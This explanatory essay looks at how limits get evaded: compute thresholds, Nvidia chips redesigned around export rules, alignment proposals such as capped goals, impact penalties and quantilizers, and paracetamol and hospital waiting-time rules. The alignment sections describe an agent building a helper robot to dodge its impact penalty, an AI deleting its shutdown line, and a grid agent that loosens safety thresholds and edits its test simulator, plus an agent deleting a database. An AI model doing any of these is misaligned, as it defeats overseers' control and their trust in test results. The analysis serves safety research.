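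Some arguments for compute thresholds have held up better than others. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but GPT-5 is a counterexample. Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would not let models catch up with others pre-trained on "orders of magnitude" more compute. The compute saving Epoch describes is one order of magnitude, so their expectation was not clearly wrong, and they had suggested that regulators allow a safety margin of about that size.

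Their advice to count only pre-training looks worse. They argued that measuring compute repeatedly would be impractical and that post-training used relatively little of it. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months, although Epoch didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year. The EU and California had already chosen to count both stages.

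### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can act on dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's capabilities, the quality of its training data, its number of users and its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

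A small distilled model that was very good at hacking could therefore come under the same duties as a large one, but only after someone discovers the capability. A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission without being asked, often before the model exists. For a designated model, the duties begin only when the Commission tells the developer of its decision. If the developer has released the model's parameters for anyone to download by then, it can't take them back.

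The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to National Law Review.

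### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The American chip rules began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips for advanced AI, fearing they would help the Chinese military. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was above a set level and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting part of the time. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by designing a chip that didn't meet one of them.

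Nvidia announced the A800 within about a month, and the H800 followed in early 2023. They were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections and essentially the same processing speed for AI training.

| Chip | Connection speed, gigabytes per second | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | No | Yes |
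| H100 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | No | No |

The limit also applied to each chip separately. A Chinese company could make up for some of the lost speed by buying more A800s, which raises K in the inequality.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s. It put the cost of the chip time at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. The slower connections may have made some of this work necessary, so the limit probably did make training harder, but better software, which the rule could not limit, reduced the effect.

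V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's compute threshold.

### The 2023 rewrite and what the controls achieved

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed condition and relied instead on total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The A800 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the main limit of 4,800. The department also used performance per unit of chip area, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by selling more powerful chips in smaller pieces.

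Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the rule began. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing speed, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a model is writing an answer, so the H20 was poor for training but good for inference. As developers relied more on inference, a rule based on processing speed restricted less of the performance they needed.

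The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 applications case by case.

People still disagree about whether the controls slowed Chinese developers. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's low costs fitted the normal trend in efficiency and made the controls more important.

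DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against the present rules, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. It is better evidence about the first rule, which left those chips out for a year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. This suggests that the controls do restrict supply, since buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for chips they could easily get legally.

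Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. Efficient methods also help American developers, who can apply them on more chips, so export controls may preserve a lead without keeping any particular capability out of reach. This matters if the concern is what a model can do rather than who builds the best one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any capability of the most advanced models will be widely available in less than a year, through models that people can download and run on a personal computer.

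## Capped goals and impact limits in alignment theory

Chip rules and compute thresholds limit what a developer can put into an AI model. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have also tried to build limits into the system itself by capping its goal, penalizing it for side effects or restricting how hard it searches for the best plan. Most of this work concerns hypothetical systems far more capable than their designers, so the evidence is mostly proofs and thought experiments, with a few tests in small simulated worlds.

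### An AI told to make a million paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts everything it can reach into them. He argued that capping the goal at exactly one million paperclips could fail to prevent this, because the AI can never be completely sure that it has made a million. It may have miscounted or its memories may be false, so it always has a reason to check again.

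The argument assumes that the AI is an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives every outcome a utility score, weights each score by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose exactly one million paperclips scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The total for an action is then its probability of success. After making the paperclips, the AI is 99.9% sure of the count, so stopping is worth 0.999. If a recount would catch and fix nine errors out of ten, recounting is worth 0.9999, so the AI recounts. The next recount is worth 0.99999. Each gain is a tenth of the previous one, but it is never zero.

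The AI obeys the cap on paperclips throughout. The harm comes from the materials and energy it takes for checking. The goal doesn't count these, so the harm belongs in U in the inequality from the first section. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, calls this by his term, "infrastructure profusion."

A footnote in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives an earlier version of the argument, about 32 paperclips. In that version, the agent keeps checking only if it loses nothing it values by using extra resources. Suppose each recount lowers utility by 0.000001. The first three recounts add 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.000009, which outweighs the loss each time. The fourth would add only 0.0000009, so the agent stops.

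That reply works if the designer sets the right penalty for using each resource the AI might use. Bostrom also expected the agent to need less effort and fewer resources to expand as technology improved, since a single self-copying space probe could gather resources indefinitely. But he accepted that an agent without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that can take resources easily and without opposition.

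A deadline also helps. If the AI must make a million paperclips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can change the result, so it has no reason to go on checking. In the inequality, T is 1. But before midnight it still has a reason to use whatever it can reach. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" helps less, because an agent that finishes early could spend the rest of time checking that it had finished.

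A programmer could instead tell the AI to switch off once it is 99% sure. The program would only have to compare a stored number with 0.99. It wouldn't have to check endlessly that it really was 99% sure, a possibility considered in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of Bostrom's footnote. The more serious objection in that discussion is that an AI that maximises the probability of success and can rewrite its own code has a reason to delete the line that switches it off early, because that line makes success less likely.

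### Agents that accept a good-enough result

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If a satisficing AI had a target of nine expected paperclips, it could stop once it was 90% sure it had made ten, and it would have no reason to recount, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Armstrong (2011) pointed out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer could also meet its target by building a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well, on average, as a satisficer in the same position. So if the satisficer has a plan that meets the target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser. This may be the easiest route for an AI that can edit its own code, and the satisficer's rule doesn't forbid it.

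A reader's comment on the post describes a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse in order to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

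Other readers objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it also has no reason to stay as it is. If two actions meet the target, the satisficer may take either, and one of them may be building a maximiser. A designer can add a tie-breaker, such as "do nothing whenever that is good enough", but the safety then comes from the tie-breaker rather than the target.

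Another proposal was to cap the utility of each outcome rather than the average. A gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips yields ten on average, so Armstrong's satisficer could accept it, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. If no outcome can score more than nine, the gamble is nearly worthless and the agent turns it down. But this agent maximises a capped score, so it again has a reason to recount its nine paperclips forever.

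*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected value equal to a target. An agent with a target of nine paperclips would avoid a plan that it expected to produce billions. But a 10% chance of 90 paperclips and a 90% chance of none also averages nine, so the target still allows very different plans.

### Charging for side effects

A designer who can't list every harm might charge the AI for changing the world at all. The AI then maximises:

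score = task reward − μ × impact

Here μ is the weight on impact. The designer also needs to cap the task reward, because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of impact.

Measuring impact requires a baseline, a description of how the world would otherwise have been. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the AI has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as someone eating their lunch. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, an AI that earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt has a reason to smash it afterwards, because the vase broke in the baseline world. The designer can avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this comparison misses delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will smash it five steps later, unless the program also predicts what happens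 after the action.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in what the AI could achieve. The designer picks a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals, that the AI is not supposed to pursue. For each auxiliary goal R, Q(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at R. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values from where doing nothing would leave them:

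penalty(s, a) = sum over all R of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

As an invented example, suppose an office robot could earn the following amounts:

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After breaking the kettle | After taking a master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reach the roof | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Water the plants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 | 7 |

If each point of penalty reduces the robot's reward by half a point, the robot loses three points of reward for breaking the kettle. It won't break the kettle to finish a job faster if the time saved is worth only two points. Taking the key damages nothing but reduces the reward even more, because it greatly increases what the robot could do. The designer doesn't have to foresee either action for the penalty to apply.

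Turner and colleagues published tests of the method in 2020. In one small grid world, an agent had to push a crate out of its way, and the shortest route left the crate stuck in a corner. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that kept the crate movable, even though its auxiliary goals were random. In larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die, the agent needed only one random auxiliary goal to finish its task and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. These results were encouraging, but the agents were not capable enough to look for a way around the penalty.

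### A second agent that does the work

A thought experiment shows one way around it. A robot earns a point for each turn that any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Some squares along the corridor give a robot the power to teleport. The designer wants to keep the robot from gaining this power, so the designer sets one auxiliary goal, which is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

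Suppose reaching the red button is worth 1,000, and each turn of delay reduces that by 10%. A robot two moves from a special square needs three turns, so it could expect 1,000 × 0.9³ = 729. Moving one step closer would raise this to 810, a penalty of 81, and moving one step further away would lower it to 656, a penalty of 73. Both penalties are far more than the blue button is worth, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest special square, as the designer hoped.

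Suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts. It stays two moves from a special square while it builds, so it incurs no penalty, and then it stands still forever. The second robot walks to a special square, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button. The penalty stays at zero because the formula measures only what the first robot can do. K in the inequality has risen from 1 to 2, as it does when an agent with a budget starts helpers that spend from the same balance.

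One reply is that a loyal second robot would count toward the penalty, since the first could ask it for help reaching the red button. But the first could instead build a robot that ignores such requests, or one that gives exactly enough help to keep the value at 729.

Another reply is that building a powerful machine in the real world takes thousands of steps, and some of them would probably change what the builder could achieve. The example proves only that the loophole exists in one simple world. Nobody has proved whether a very capable AI could usually find a low-penalty route, so that remains a matter of judgement.

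Defenders of the method also say that the formula measures power badly, and that a better measure should be easier to find than a complete list of human values. That seems fair, but such a measure would have to cover anyone or anything the AI builds, persuades or pays to act for it.

If a designer turns an impact penalty into a cap on each action, an agent can also get around it by splitting a plan into smaller actions. With a limit of 5 per action, the agent can take 100 actions with a penalty of 4 each, for a total of 400. Subtracting every penalty from the agent's score would count all 400. But if the designer sets the penalties high enough to rule out every harmful plan, doing nothing may always score best.

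### Sampling from the top fraction

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a limit on how selective an AI can be. Her quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans a company's employees might write. It ranks the actions by expected performance on the task, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

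Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 10%. The quantilizer picks from the best 100, so each of those plans now has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as before. In general, if B(a) is the trusted probability of action a and P(a) is the quantilizer's, then:

P(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Let c(a) be any harm the action does, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

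expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

If the average employee's plan does $2 of damage that the ranking ignores, the bound works out as follows:

| q | Plans left | Most damage to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | $2 |
| 10% | 100 | $20 |
| 1% | 10 | $200 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $2,000 |

The last row shows a maximiser, which always takes the top plan. If that plan is the only harmful one, the maximiser does $2,000 of damage, because an average of $2 across 1,000 plans adds up to $2,000. A smaller q allows better plans but gives a weaker guarantee.

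The bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, unlike a list of forbidden actions. Any method that guarantees this bound for every possible harm must keep each action's probability at or below B(a)/q. The quantilizer puts as much probability on the best-ranked actions as this limit allows.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one employee plan in a million would do $1 billion of damage, the average damage is $1,000 a plan, and a quantilizer with q at 1% could raise it to $100,000. The guarantee also holds only if the actions are as safe when the AI takes them as when a person does. An employee who writes a risky script may watch it run and stop it, while an AI that produces the same script may not.

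The bound also applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and an employee takes each with a probability of 1%, and so takes all three once in a million times. A quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses each step separately could take each with a probability of 10%, and all three once in 1,000 times, which multiplies the risk by 1,000 instead of 10. If the quantilizer chooses whole plans instead, the factor stays at 10, but it can't make each step as good.

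### Meeting a cap on the average

Quantilizers limit average harm, as would a rule that an AI may do at most $1 of harm per run on average. A system that does no harm in 999 runs out of 1,000 and $900 of harm in the other complies with that rule, because its average is 90 cents. A system that does 90 cents of harm on every run has the same average, but its owner would notice the problem on the first day.

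A 100-run test of the first system would probably miss the danger, because the chance of seeing no disaster is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The tester would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet an owner who uses the system 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

An average cap still limits how often disasters happen. If harm can't be negative, an average of at most $1 means that, in the long term, at most one run in 900 can cost $900 or more. That may be acceptable when the loss is money and the owner can afford it. It is less reassuring when the loss would put the owner out of business, because harmless runs lower the average but don't undo the bankruptcy.

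A second limit could apply only to the worst runs. The worst 1% of this system's runs cost $90 on average, so capping that average at $10 would rule the system out. The 95% value at risk, the kind of measure that JPMorgan's trading desk had to keep within a limit, would be zero here. In either case, somebody has to estimate the frequency of events that may never have happened.

### How far to push an imperfect proxy

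Several formal results concern how strongly an AI can optimise a proxy before the true goal suffers. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied subset proxies, which leave out some of the features that matter. These proxies force the same kind of trade-off as the one between happiness and beauty in Neth's example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which an AI keeps reducing the omitted features indefinitely and the true value becomes arbitrarily low.

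Suppose a company has 100 hours to divide between speed and safety. Its true benefit is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each, so each extra hour on either adds less than the last. The AI's goal includes only speed.

| Hours on speed | Hours on safety | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

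Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does more and more damage. Capping speed at 60 hours would keep the benefit at 7.78 if the AI left the other 40 hours for safety and didn't use them to check its work. The company could choose a good cap only if it knew roughly how much safety was worth, and then it could have put safety in the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the goal as they see results, or requiring the AI to leave features the goal doesn't mention as they are, which is a kind of impact limit.

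A proxy can also include everything that matters and still contain errors, a case called regressional Goodhart. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this case by keeping only the options that score highest on the proxy, the same kind of selection a quantilizer makes.

If the measure's errors have light tails, as in a bell curve, very large errors are rare and a high score usually reflects a good option. If the errors have heavy tails, the top scores come mostly from huge errors. The measure may then become useless at high scores, or choosing higher scores may make the true result worse.

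How selective one can safely be depends heavily on how the measure's error is distributed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the error follows a bell curve, the measure stays informative until one selects roughly the top 1 in 50 billion. If the error is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, being no more selective than the top 14% at the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

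Their simulation shows how this could happen. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever it has already shown them, and the measure underestimates this effect. The correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the program, the one that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The researchers describe the example as suggestive and don't claim that it shows what real recommendation systems do.

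These results mostly assume that the size of the error does not depend on the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops that assumption. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, optimising the measure still improves the goal, even when the two are related. But in one case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the true result is poor, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and the decline is faster when the tail is lighter. A cap on selection that looks cautious for one kind of error may therefore be far too loose for another with lighter tails.

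*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This also makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. A developer who stops early to be safe can't tell whether they stopped early enough or how much useful performance they gave up.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI agent whose goal scores only outcomes, and not how the agent reached them, causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains a very large amount of information about what people want. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger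 them. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

The size of the "very large" amount of information depends on the inputs. The bound is a measure of how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If catastrophe means scoring below 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and that chance is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the rest.

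Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. They penalise the agent for moving away from a starting policy that uses no information about the world or about people's wishes. However little information the goal may contain, some pair of goal and penalty strength does better than the starting policy, as long as some of the equally good starting options could turn out better than others. This supports limiting capability when a proxy is imperfect. But the theorem proves only that a suitable pair exists. It doesn't give a way to find one, show that a developer's existing goal is suitable, or guarantee more than a tiny improvement.

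The penalty in this theorem is also an average, so an agent can incur only a small penalty and still make a rare disaster much more likely. Suppose the starting policy takes a disastrous action once in a million times, and the agent raises that to once in 100. The penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is only about 0.08, because the agent behaves as before the other 99% of the time. If the disastrous action scores 1,000 on the proxy, the change adds about 10 to the average score. Unless the developer weights the penalty more than 100 times as heavily as the score, the agent gains from the change. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites an earlier proof that with heavy-tailed rewards, an agent can always get a very high proxy score with a small penalty and a poor true result. A quantilizer with q at 10% could make the disastrous action at most ten times as likely, or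 once in 100,000.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting policy is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. That is plausible for a power grid with many safeguards, but less so for a company like PocketOS, where an agent with no special skill deleted the database in one request. Keeping an agent close to simple behaviour protects a company only if permissions already keep simple mistakes from doing much harm.

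## Two limits that were evaded or gamed and still seem to have saved lives

An AI that maximises a goal would keep looking for a way around any limit that hindered it, but many people don't. In September 1998 the British government limited the size of the packs shops could sell of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in an overdose. Anyone could get around the limit by visiting a second shop, yet deaths from paracetamol poisoning fell in England and Wales. A few years later, English hospitals gamed a limit on waiting times in emergency departments, but that limit also seems to have prevented deaths.

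### Smaller packs of paracetamol

The law lowered C, the amount in one pack in the first section's inequality, but did little about K, the number of packs. Morgan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* that the law also limited a single purchase, but much more loosely. Retailers voluntarily agreed to a stricter limit. Neither rule restricted how many shops a person visited or how much they kept at home.

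Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, studied paracetamol deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009. They counted deaths that involved no other drug and that coroners had recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent. They used an interrupted time series, fitting a line to the deaths in the 23 quarters before the law and extending it over the 45 quarters afterwards to estimate how many deaths there would have been without the law.

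Deaths after the law averaged 17 a quarter fewer than the trend line predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 25. That is a fall of about 43%, or 765 fewer deaths in just over 11 years. Including accidental poisonings raises that number to 990.

Deaths had been rising before 1998, and the rise might have stopped even without the law. Hawton and colleagues therefore also made a cautious estimate, assuming that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 1998 level, and still found a fall of 35%.

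The evidence on liver damage is weaker. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol were 61% lower than expected from the earlier trend, but the cautious estimate for registrations was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in transplants. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a Scottish study, mistakenly gives 61% as the fall in deaths.

People kept taking overdoses. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) report in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* that an Oxford hospital saw an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year from 1993 to 1998 and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. Some shorter studies elsewhere found fewer hospital admissions. But if the Oxford figures are typical, the law mainly made overdoses less dangerous. The same research group had earlier found that overdoses became smaller after 1998.

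### Other explanations for the fall

Paracetamol deaths fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 in the six years after, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007). Morgan and colleagues doubted that the law had caused the fall. Deaths from other kinds of poisoning were falling too, so paracetamol deaths might have fallen anyway.

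Hawton and colleagues answered this with their longer series. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, compared with 43% for paracetamol, and showed no sudden drop when the law took effect. Adjusting for those deaths, or for the overall suicide rate, barely changed the result.

The timing is less convincing. Manufacturers began changing their packs about nine months before the law took effect. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting date back to January 1998, they still found a significant fall over the whole period, but the sudden drop disappeared. A gradual change of packs might well have produced a gradual fall. But Hawton and colleagues also rely on the sudden drop to rule out better hospital treatment as the main cause, because treatment improved gradually, and that argument is weaker without a clear drop.

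Scotland had the same law, but two studies there found no benefit, and in one of them deaths appeared to have risen. Hawton and colleagues mention the Scottish results but don't explain them. Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so a proportionate fall would be about two deaths a quarter, which chance variation could easily hide. That doesn't explain why deaths would rise, though.

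People might also have switched to other methods (displacement). *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, puts the rate of suicide by other methods after the law at 98% of the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 94% to 102%. This estimate shows no sign of switching, but it can't rule it out. The fall of 17 deaths a quarter is 68 a year, while about 4,700 people a year died by other methods. Even if all 68 had switched, deaths by other methods would have risen by only about 1.5%, too little to detect.

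### Why a small obstacle can matter

Many overdoses are impulsive, which is the best reason to think that most people did not switch. Gunnell and colleagues interviewed 60 patients at an Oxford hospital who had taken relatively large overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first seriously thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. More than half had used tablets already at home.

In such a crisis, a smaller supply at home can keep an overdose from being fatal. A trip to a shop also takes time, during which the impulse may pass or someone may step in. The limit works here because many people in that state don't do the planning needed to evade it.

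Nine of the 60 patients knew about the limit on paracetamol sales and had bought their tablets in more than one transaction. Of the 58 who answered the question, 52 said they would still have taken a paracetamol overdose if the packs had been smaller. This is weaker evidence against the limit than it seems, because the researchers chose patients who had taken larger overdoses, the people the limit had affected least. With smaller packs, someone who would still have taken an overdose might have taken a less dangerous one.

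*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) studied 127 patients at the same hospital, without selecting for larger overdoses, and found that 77% had used only paracetamol from home. Those who had bought it for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (an average of 11 against 7), and patients who had bought at least some of it needed the antidote more often (71% against 43%). The limit therefore gives the least protection to the people in the greatest danger. Brand and colleagues recommend storing medicines securely at home and considering smaller packs.

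Ireland's experience raises doubts about how much smaller packs would add. It introduced a stricter pack limit in 2001, but Gunnell and colleagues compared the size of overdoses in the two countries from 2002 to 2007 and found no major difference. People in Ireland had used more packs. In the inequality, C was lower and K was higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether Irish shops were selling several packs at once or households were keeping more packs.

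Overdoses in both countries also clustered at amounts equal to whole packs. This suggests that many people took the contents of one or two packs and stopped there, though such clustering can also be a sign of evasion.

A pack limit can't do much about the distress that leads to an overdose. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs as a way to make impulsive overdoses less dangerous, but predicts they will have little effect on repeat overdoses and recommends follow-up care to reduce those. In England and Wales, paracetamol poisoning still killed an average of 121 people a year from 2000 to 2009.

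### The four-hour target

English hospitals faced the waiting-time limit in their emergency departments every day and had plenty of time to plan for it. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the share to 95% in 2010.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes strong pressure on hospitals to meet the target. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for every late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target risked losing their jobs.

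*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes other gaming in the early years besides the ambulance queues and relabelled stretchers. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for the period when the government measured their performance. The ambulance queues may have delayed help for other seriously ill people.

Gaming a different waiting-time target clearly caused harm. One hospital saw new eye patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, a harm that belongs in U.

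Hospitals seem to have exaggerated a real improvement in emergency department waiting times. In the official figures, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%.

Bevan and Hood also classify a peak in the number of patients leaving right at the four-hour mark as gaming. But like other bunching, the peak doesn't show how people responded to the limit. Staff could produce it by recording false times, by admitting patients to a ward only to end the recorded wait, or by treating people sooner because the deadline is close.

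### Using the spike to estimate deaths

Gruber and colleagues studied records of 24.7 million visits from April 2011 to March 2013 and found a large spike in waits just short of four hours. They checked for false times by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait, since invented times tend to favour some digits. Fewer than 1% of the records seemed to be wrong.

They had no comparison group, because the target covered all of England at once and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before it, so they used the spike instead. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts for waits shorter than three hours or longer than about six hours and 40 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how long patients between those limits would have waited without the target.

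By this estimate, the target cut the average wait of patients in that range by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients whose waits it brought below four hours saved an average of 59 minutes.

Comparing deaths takes another step. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so hurrying some of them through raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if the target harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate that this change in the mix would produce by itself:

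expected death rate = share not moved × their expected rate + share moved × their expected rate

The table shows how this works with invented numbers for 1,000 patients who leave between three and four hours after arriving.

| Patients | Number | Expected death rate within 30 days | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have left in that hour anyway | 700 | 2.5% | 17.5 |
| Would have left after four hours without the target | 300 | 3.5% | 10.5 |
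| Total | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

If only 24 of the 1,000 die, the death rate is 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14%. Gruber and colleagues estimated the same reduction among affected patients. The version they published in 2023, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, also reports 21 minutes and 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The percentage is smaller mainly because many more patients die of any cause over a year than over a month.

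The records also show doctors getting around the time limit. The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, but the extra admissions led to no measurable increase in hospital treatment. Doctors apparently admitted many of these patients mainly to get them out of the emergency department on time. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues think shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, they call this strong evidence but not proof of cause.

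### Assumptions behind the 14%

The estimate assumes that the target did not change the care of patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected a patient with a broken wrist to hurry someone near the deadline, the estimate would use the wrong baseline. Gruber and colleagues found that a backlog of patients close to four hours did delay new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours, but not those likely to leave sooner.

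They also assume that doctors did not choose which patients to hurry by how ill they were. To test this, they applied their method to facts that the target couldn't change, such as a patient's age, where it should find no effect. It found none for age or arrival by ambulance, but it did find small differences for sex and earlier illnesses. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because only three or four patients in a typical department were near the deadline at any time.

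A third assumption is that the target did not worsen care for patients who had already missed the deadline. Once a patient was late, the hospital had less reason to hurry. If these patients received worse care as a result, the target would have raised their death rate. The method uses that rate to estimate how many of the hurried patients would have died without the target, so it would overstate the number of lives saved.

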